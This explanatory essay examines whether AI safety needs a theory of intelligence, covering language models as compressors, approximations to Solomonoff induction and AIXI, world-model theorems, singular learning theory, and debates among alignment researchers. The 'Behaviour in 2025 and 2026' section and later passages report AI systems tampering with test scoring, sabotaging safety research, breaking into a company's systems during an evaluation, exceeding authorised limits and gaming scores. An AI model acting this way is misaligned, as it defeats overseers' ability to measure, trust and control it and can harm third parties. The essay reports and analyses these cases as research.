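If language models are general predictors, they should also predict data unlike their training text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested this by using language models to compress files. A technique called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. A symbol to which the predictor gave probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about 10. A language model's training loss measures the same quantity, so training it to predict text also trains it to compress text.

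They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a share of the original, so lower is better.

| | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general-purpose program | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| PNG, designed for images | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC, designed for sound | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
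| Chinchilla, a large language model | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, compressed images and speech better than the specialised programs, despite training mainly on text. The abstract gives even better figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. The small transformer more than doubled the size of the images and speech, so the transformer design and the loss don't by themselves explain Chinchilla's generality.

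These figures leave out the size of the compressor. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, so the compressed file and the model together are about 140 times as large as the original. Solomonoff induction favours short programs, and a program that includes Chinchilla's parameters is very long. Another method trains the network while it compresses the data, and counts the short training script instead of the parameters, but Delétang and colleagues did not use it because it required too much computation. Their test is therefore good evidence that a large network can adapt to unfamiliar data, but it does not show that the network has found a short description of that data.

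Later work accepts the result for text but qualifies the one for images. *Know Your Limits* (2025) calls large language models by far the most effective compressors of language. *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression* (2024) points out that the earlier test used greyscale images, and that applying the method to colour images by treating each channel as a separate greyscale image has many limitations.

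### Where the network's prior comes from

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that the training loss rewards a network for matching the mixture of sources that produced the data, whether or not those sources have short programs. If 90% of the training sequences come from source A and 10% from source B, the ideal network starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A, even if B has the shorter program. In the experiment with random programs, the researchers built the preference for short programs into the data. For a language model, the mixture depends on what people wrote and what developers selected. More computing power can bring the network closer to that mixture, but does not turn the mixture into the universal prior.

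The objection is right about the loss, but networks may get a preference for simplicity from their design. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite evidence that untrained networks lean towards simple functions. However, this preference differs from the one in the universal prior, which ignores how long a program takes to run. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot do a calculation with thousands of successive steps in one pass unless it finds a shortcut. Writing out intermediate steps helps, but a language model still favours patterns that are quick to compute and common in human writing.

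These differences matter for arguments that depend on details of the universal prior. Some reference machines can give a large weight to a dogmatic prior, or to a hypothesis about distant beings who manipulate predictions. To show that a trained network has the same problem, someone would have to explain how training could produce it.

### Good on average, bad in rare cases

Even a network that is very close to the ideal on average can be far from it in particular cases. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measure the gap between a network and the ideal predictor by η, the extra training loss in bits, added up over a whole sequence. If a source has weight *w* in the prior, their limit on the network's total squared error is

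1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The ideal predictor has only the first term, which grows slowly as sources get rarer. If η is 0.001, the imperfection adds at most about 1 to the total error for a source with a weight of one in a thousand, but it can add about a million for a source with a weight of one in a billion.

The proof that such large errors are possible uses a predictor that matches the ideal one except after one rare opening sequence. Suppose that sequence has a probability of one in a billion, and the predictor guesses the next million symbols at random. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, so the average extra loss is at most a million divided by a billion, or 0.001 bits. But in an environment that always begins with that sequence, the predictor makes all million random guesses every time.

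When Li and Teng average over environments according to the prior, the extra error is only proportional to η. A network can therefore do very well on broad tests and fail badly in an environment that the tests almost never include. Li and Teng also show that if no environment is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the error limit grows in proportion to log C + Cη, which is about 11 when C = 1,000 and η = 0.001. Developers can reduce the risk of such failures by adding training data for rare but important tasks, which keeps C small.

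This is a worst-case result, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces a predictor that fails in this way. But the training loss barely penalizes such failures, and some of the situations that matter most for safety are rare.

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can get close to the ideal. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) says that the halting problem rules out computing even a good approximation to the universal mixture, while Grau-Moya and colleagues say that training can in principle produce good approximations. The claims are compatible if "in principle" means raising the limits on program length and running time without end. Each version of the mixture with fixed limits is computable, but there is no general method for determining how far it is from the ideal.

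### Adding planning

A predictor doesn't choose actions. Genewein and colleagues, who see training on internet text as approximate universal prediction, say that the theory of AIXI suggests adding explicit planning to produce a general agent. Developers already do something similar by giving models software for searching, using tools and spending more computing time on hard problems. They also train models further with rewards, which may teach the models to plan without a separate planning program.

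Genewein and colleagues say that it is an open question how closely either method matches the ideal, and that current models have trouble with continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not immediately enough for engineers to build a modern engine. The comparison is a good one, except that nobody has shown that trained agents approximate AIXI, while engines are known to obey thermodynamics.

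### What a capable agent must know

The claim about knowledge of the world is better supported. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, however it was designed or trained.

The setting is an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It receives goals such as "reach the workshop, then the office", and a goal may offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

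An observer can recover the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. The observer tells the robot to push the door 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times. A robot that chooses well will switch from one goal to the other when *k* is close to 70, which reveals the probability. The general result is

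error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, and the error is the difference between P and the observer's estimate of it. With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps (*n* = 101), the error is at most about 0.07. For an agent only a tenth as successful as the best one, δ is 0.9 and the limit rises to about 0.2. If that agent is still a tenth as successful as the best one on goals of 10,001 steps, the limit falls to about 0.02. Even an agent that often fails must therefore know its environment well if it can sometimes achieve very long goals.

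The theorem allows large gaps in what the agent knows about rare events. If an action causes an accident with probability 0.001, the formula with *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1 permits an error of almost 0.005, about five times the true probability. An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need a model. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices, even if perfect, reveal no useful information about the probabilities.

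They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses this unevenness by analyzing one transition between states at a time. It uses goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition, so an agent doesn't have to be reliable at every goal.

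The theorem is compatible with Kim and Lee's result, in which an agent approaches optimal behaviour without an explicit model of its environment. Their agent maximises a single stream of rewards, while the theorem applies to agents that accept many different goals. The theorem also places no conditions on how an agent works inside, so an agent trained without an explicit model can satisfy it if its choices contain enough information for someone else to build one.

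This result supports arguments on both sides of the debate about risk. An agent that can carry out long and varied tasks must know a lot about the effects of its actions, and could use that knowledge in harmful plans. But in some complex and unpredictable systems, nobody can learn an accurate model, so an agent has no guarantee of success at long tasks there. Richens and colleagues also suggest that people could extract an agent's model and use it to check the agent's plans. Their proof does not cover partly hidden environments, such as the real world, and it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

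### What training leaves undetermined

Knowledge of the world doesn't determine what an agent will use it for. In the theorem about world models, the agent is given its goals. Working out an unknown goal is a different problem, and Richens and colleagues note that an agent's reward function can be fully determined only from its best policies in several environments.

As Turner argued, reward shapes a network during training but does not necessarily become its goal. Networks with different goals may also earn the same reward. Suppose developers train an assistant using marks from an examiner who never makes a mistake. A network that aims for accuracy would give the same answers as one that aims for high marks, or one that has many good habits but no overall aim. More questions of the same kind would not distinguish these networks, because they would differ only if the examiner made a mistake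 or the network could influence the marks.

Today's neural networks also differ from ideal agents in having uneven abilities. Some arguments about AIXI assume it is good at everything relevant, but a long plan can fail because of one weak skill. If a plan has 20 steps and a system has an independent 95% chance of succeeding at each, the whole plan works only 36% of the time. This makes some disaster scenarios less likely for current systems, though a system with one very strong skill, such as breaking into computers, can still do harm.

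Some people who expect disaster accept all these differences but reply that their argument has always been about systems that can pursue long-term goals in the world better than people can, not about today's networks. AI companies are trying to build such systems. On this view, good behaviour by a weaker system is little evidence that a stronger one will be safe. This is a fair reply about what the argument covers, but if today's systems are too different from the ideal agent to provide evidence against the theory, their misbehaviour can't be strong evidence for it.

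### Behaviour in 2025 and 2026

The theory of reward-seeking agents predicts that a capable system will exploit its scoring when it can. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports such behaviour in OpenAI's o3, which sometimes tampered with the way a test measured its work instead of doing the task. It did so in about 30% of attempts at a set of AI research tasks, where it could see the scoring code, but in under 1% of attempts at a larger set of other tasks.

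An agent that wanted the highest score would behave like this. A network would also behave like this if training rewards had taught it a habit of exploiting any scoring code it could see. The habit is the simpler explanation. METR was testing the model, not training it, so a high score brought no reward, though the model might have thought it was still in training.

An experiment at Anthropic separates the two explanations better. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat. As it learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging research on AI safety. They then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. An agent that cared only about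 reward would have had little reason to change, since cheating was rewarded equally in both cases. What the model learned seems to have depended on what cheating meant in context as well as on the reward.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded in an August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing the answers. Of all the cases, this one most resembles the agent Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe, which experiments to find out what determines its reward.

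Training could also explain this behavior, because it can strengthen a habit of working out what the grader rewards, and a system may follow that habit far beyond what anyone wanted. The theory of reward-seeking agents also predicts that an agent which learns to control its score will try to keep that control. METR's finding about motive does not establish this. Researchers could test it by letting agents secure future scores by doing worse on the current task, or by removing the scorer and seeing whether the behavior stops. The incident still shows that a system can do serious harm in pursuit of a score, whether or not it resembles AIXI in other ways.

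In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The power-seeking theorems suggest that some agents would overstep such limits, because extra access helps with many goals. But a model would also overstep them if its training rewarded finished tasks and rarely penalised it for exceeding its permissions. To support the power-seeking account, evaluators would need to find that the model sought access it did not need for the task and kept it for later use. Ignoring a restriction to finish a task is dangerous enough to justify delaying a release, but it is only weak evidence of a general tendency to seek power.

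## Does AI safety need a theory of intelligence?

Some researchers think that only a mathematical theory of agents can make powerful AI safe, while others expect such a theory to come too late or to describe systems that nobody builds. Researchers often cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system is optimizing for a high score or repeating learned behaviour. A theory would be most useful for predicting how systems stronger than today's will behave. No existing theory does this for trained networks, but much of the case for worrying about AI does not depend on having one.

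### Why experiments may not be enough

Vanessa Kosoy, who runs the learning-theoretic agenda, told the interviewer Will Petillo that nobody can reliably extrapolate from experiments without an underlying theory. Suppose developers test ten generations of a system and find that each follows instructions a little more reliably than the last. They can use this trend to forecast the eleventh only if its cause still operates. A more capable system might behave completely differently, much as steadily cooling water suddenly freezes. Developers might also switch to another kind of algorithm, in which case the old measurements would be of little use.

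*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) gives two further reasons for wanting a theory. The first is that researchers could prove a design safe within a mathematical model, or at least support the claim with well-tested conjectures, as cryptographers do. Such a proof would protect people only if its assumptions held in the real system, just as a secure protocol does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. But Kosoy thinks a list of assumptions is easier to check than a long informal argument in which any step may contain a mistake. The second reason is that a theory would give researchers a vocabulary for reasoning about AI, as the concepts of heat, work and entropy help engineers reason about engines even when they calculate nothing.

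Kosoy hopes that researchers will eventually combine her theory with a theory of deep learning, or use it to design new algorithms that people understand from the start. Failing that, they could reason by analogy. For example, deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the value of each action, is based on a simpler method that mathematicians understand well, although the proofs for the simpler method do not carry over to the network.

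### Rockets and steam engines

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2018 dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem", that AI safety needs a theory of intelligence. He imagined people who build powerful rockets without knowing calculus or Newton's mechanics and plan to reach the Moon by pointing a rocket at it. A bigger engine would not help them, because the Moon moves and gravity bends the rocket's path. The mathematicians in the dialogue therefore study an idealised problem, how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth for ever. Yudkowsky saw MIRI's work on ideal agents as the same kind of study.

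An earlier MIRI article, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, answers people who ask exactly what would go wrong without such work. MIRI's researchers studied uncertainty about unproved mathematics because the standard descriptions of rational agents assume unlimited reasoning, and so do not fit any machine that people could build. They did not have in mind a particular AI system that would fail for lack of a theory.

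The comparison with rockets assumes that intelligence follows laws about as simple as Newton's, which critics dispute. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) uses a comparison with steam engines, which requires a weaker assumption. Engineers improved steam engines by trial and error long before anyone understood heat. After a boat's boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817, killing ten people, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. It also called for research into the underlying theory, and thermodynamics followed decades later.

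The history of steam boilers also supports sceptics who doubt that safety needs a theory, since valves and pressure tests do not require thermodynamics. But engineers could study a boiler that had exploded and build a better one. Developers of advanced AI might not get a second attempt if a failure could be permanent.

Singular learning theory, which Hoogland works on, shows how a sudden change could arise in an idealised learner. A network can often fit its training data in several ways. For each one, the theory gives a quantity called free energy, which is roughly

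F = nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss. The learning coefficient, λ, is lower for simpler solutions, which the network can implement with many slightly different settings. A Bayesian learner assigns a higher probability to the solution with the lower F, and each unit of difference in F multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 20. With 8,000 examples, the learner favours the simple solution by about 19,000 to 1. With 10,000, it favours the complex one by about 2,700 to 1. Someone who tested the learner with only up to 8,000 examples would see no sign of this change, and the two solutions might behave very differently in a new situation.

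This supports Kosoy's claim that a trend can break without warning, but only for an idealised learner that weighs all possible settings of a network against each other. Real training adjusts one network step by step. Hoogland accepts that this leaves a gap, which researchers have to bridge by checking the theory's predictions against real networks.

### Is there a simple theory to find?

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the assumption that a simple and powerful theory can describe intelligence. He called this assumption "realism about rationality". Physicists can calculate momentum with a short equation, but biologists have no such equation for an animal's evolutionary fitness, which depends on almost everything about the animal and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness, because human minds and neural networks are both messy. He did not count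 AIXI as such a theory, just as he would not call physics a simple and powerful description of biology.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the opposite view in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that bees have brains specialised for building hives, but the kind of brain that first made stone handaxes later designed nuclear reactors. They infer that some common pattern underlies these abilities and that people could come to understand it. They allow that a language model may have no complete short description, but compare this to fire, which scientists understand even though nobody can predict where each ember from a burning log will land.

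Their argument shows that there is something to explain, but not that the explanation is short. Ngo had already pointed out that an animal can thrive in a new environment even though fitness remains hard to formalise. A looser theory could still be useful. Biologists can predict that bacteria will evolve resistance to an overused antibiotic, although they cannot calculate the fitness of every bacterium. Developers could use a similarly loose theory of intelligence to anticipate problems, but it would not give them the proofs Kosoy wants.

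Ngo later wrote, in the discussion of *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), that he now held a view very close to the one he had criticised. Another participant compared the field to string theory, saying that researchers in agent foundations study extreme cases and make no testable predictions about existing systems. Altair replied that he is trying to develop a theory that makes such predictions. So far there are few examples. One is the theorem that capable agents must have learned a model of their world, which Richens and colleagues tested on trained agents.

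### Would the theory fit the systems that people build?

Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI a grant. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), he took MIRI's case to be that people will be unable to intervene once some systems become capable enough, that designers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes, and that even a minor mistake could be catastrophic.

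Dewey agreed that AIXI is not such an account, and that people should be very worried if nobody can describe what an advanced system is doing. But he doubted that MIRI's work would provide that description. He had found no case where a complete set of axioms helped anyone predict or fix a problem in an AI system. For example, an engineer might describe a recurrent network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction and still not understand how it could fail.

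Dewey also noted that few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviews suggested that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. This is fairly weak evidence. Dewey thought that MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up.

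Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help developers if little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other research to provide much of the same help, especially research on training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. His doubt about the theory's relevance has held up well. The most capable systems turned out to be trained networks, and the experiments that taught networks to imitate Solomonoff induction tested how well the networks predict, not whether the theory could make a deployed system safer.

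Kosoy answers critics like Dewey with a dilemma about any aspect of agency that researchers do not understand. If an AI system lacks that aspect, it is probably too weak to protect people from dangerous AI. If the system has it, the system probably will not share human values, because nobody knows how that aspect works and human values are a very small fraction of possible values. The first half of the dilemma depends on the assumption that people will need a powerful AI to defend them. The second depends on the assumption that developers cannot correct a system's behaviour without understanding what produces it, which many empirical researchers would reject.

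### Progress without a theory

An experiment from August 2026 shows what researchers can achieve by testing alone. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and obeying jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). The agents proposed training methods and data, used them to train a model further, and looked for methods that improved its results on several safety tests while largely preserving its general abilities.

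Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents found fixes for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on tests withheld from the agents, on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If the original score had been 60 out of 100, the agents would have raised it to 94 and the human researchers to 68.

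This is strong evidence that developers can reduce known failures without a theory of intelligence. But the agents could work only on failures that existing tests measure. A model that deceived people only when it predicted with high confidence that nobody could check might still get a high score. A model 4.7 times larger may also be far from superhuman, so the study provides little evidence about the extrapolation that worries Kosoy. Chen and colleagues write that it is hard to measure whether automating this research brings aligned AI closer.

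In an earlier Anthropic study, automated researchers gamed their scores in ways the experimenters had not anticipated. The experimenters concluded that designing good tests was becoming the main bottleneck.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* also warns that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of ten checks has a 30% chance of missing a flaw. If the checks are independent, all ten will miss it only about six times in a million. If they share a blind spot, all ten will miss it 30% of the time.

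Kosoy wants theorists to suggest which experiments to run and experimenters to find new phenomena for theorists to explain. She thinks that theory has fallen behind and that extra researchers would do the most good there.

### Who still works on it

MIRI no longer prioritises this research. Yudkowsky and Soares came to believe that their past efforts had failed, and knew of no new direction promising enough to become the organisation's focus. According to Kosoy, MIRI turned to public outreach and policy because it expected dangerous AI to arrive before anyone could finish the theory.

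Kosoy, whose work MIRI has helped fund, disagreed with this change. She argued that a successful policy to delay AI would only buy time, which would be best spent building the theory. She told Petillo that AI capable of threatening human existence was probably several decades away. That estimate predates the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 and now looks optimistic. In 2023 she was fairly confident that her programme would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time.

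Hutter and Cole Wyeth continue to develop universal AI, and Wyeth contributed to *From AGI to ASI* while working at Google DeepMind. The field is still small. *Theory*, part of an online survey of AI safety research, lists ten papers under agent foundations and six under Kosoy's agenda. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair writes that most people who could join the field would do more good by helping to slow AI down. He continues with theory because he thinks his own strengths lie there.

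One research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), *AISI's Learning Theory*, warns that without a good theory of training, developers are in effect building AGI by trial and error. It cites Kosoy's work and calls for guarantees about agents that can run on real hardware, rather than about Solomonoff induction. But most of the agenda concerns trained networks, with questions such as why a network learns one particular function out of the many that fit its data, and when good behaviour in training will carry over to new situations.

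Genewein and colleagues accept that people may build superintelligence before the theory is complete, and they suggest that predicting AI capabilities may require putting experiments first and using theory to support them. They also mention that AI systems have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. Such systems could help with Kosoy's agenda, which she says contains many problems that researchers can work on in parallel, but they would help less with specifying what to prove.

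### Does the case for risk depend on the theory?

Kosoy became convinced of the danger through the mathematics. Once she could describe values as a utility function and an agent as something that maximises it, she saw that nothing in the model required the agent to care about people. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, write that the core arguments of their book do not depend on whether anyone can understand intelligence. They argue that people keep building smarter machines that they do not control, and that a sufficiently smart machine outside human control would kill everyone. In their view, whether anyone can understand intelligence matters mainly for deciding what to do after the race to build superintelligence has stopped.

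| Argument for risk | Main support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Capable agents will seek power or seize their reward | Theorems and arguments about ideal agents | Whether trained networks resemble those agents |
| AI systems already cheat and exceed their limits | Tests and incidents | Whether stronger systems will do far more harm |
| Developers will give AI more freedom than they can supervise | Competition and the cost of supervision | Whether the systems will use that freedom harmfully |
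| People should not build powerful systems they do not understand | General caution | How likely a disaster is |

Only the first argument rests on theorems. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was harmful whichever theory of intelligence is correct. The argument from competition does not need a theorem either. Genewein and colleagues point out that human feedback is slow and expensive, which pressures developers to make systems more autonomous. As people correct the systems less often, the systems have to rely more on their own objectives.

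Anyone who rejects the theorems still has to explain why the harm would become catastrophic. Kosoy says nobody can reliably extrapolate from weaker systems to stronger ones without a theory. This is a problem for anyone who concludes from the incidents of 2026 that a stronger system will take permanent control, and also for anyone who concludes from better test scores that a stronger system will be safe.

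Kosoy also uses an informal argument from Soares that strong enough optimisation tends to produce capable agents but does not tend to give them human values. The main example is evolution, which produced human intelligence by blind trial and error. This is a reason for concern, but AI developers, unlike evolution, deliberately try to give their systems particular values and can correct some of their mistakes.

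General caution can justify testing a system thoroughly or delaying its release even if the chance of disaster is small, but it cannot show that disaster is likely. To support their claim that everyone will die, Yudkowsky and Soares need reasons to think that capable systems will have goals that conflict with human survival, and that people will fail to notice or correct this in time. Theorems about ideal agents could provide part of that support if trained systems resemble those agents closely enough. Otherwise, that part has to come from evidence about what training produces.
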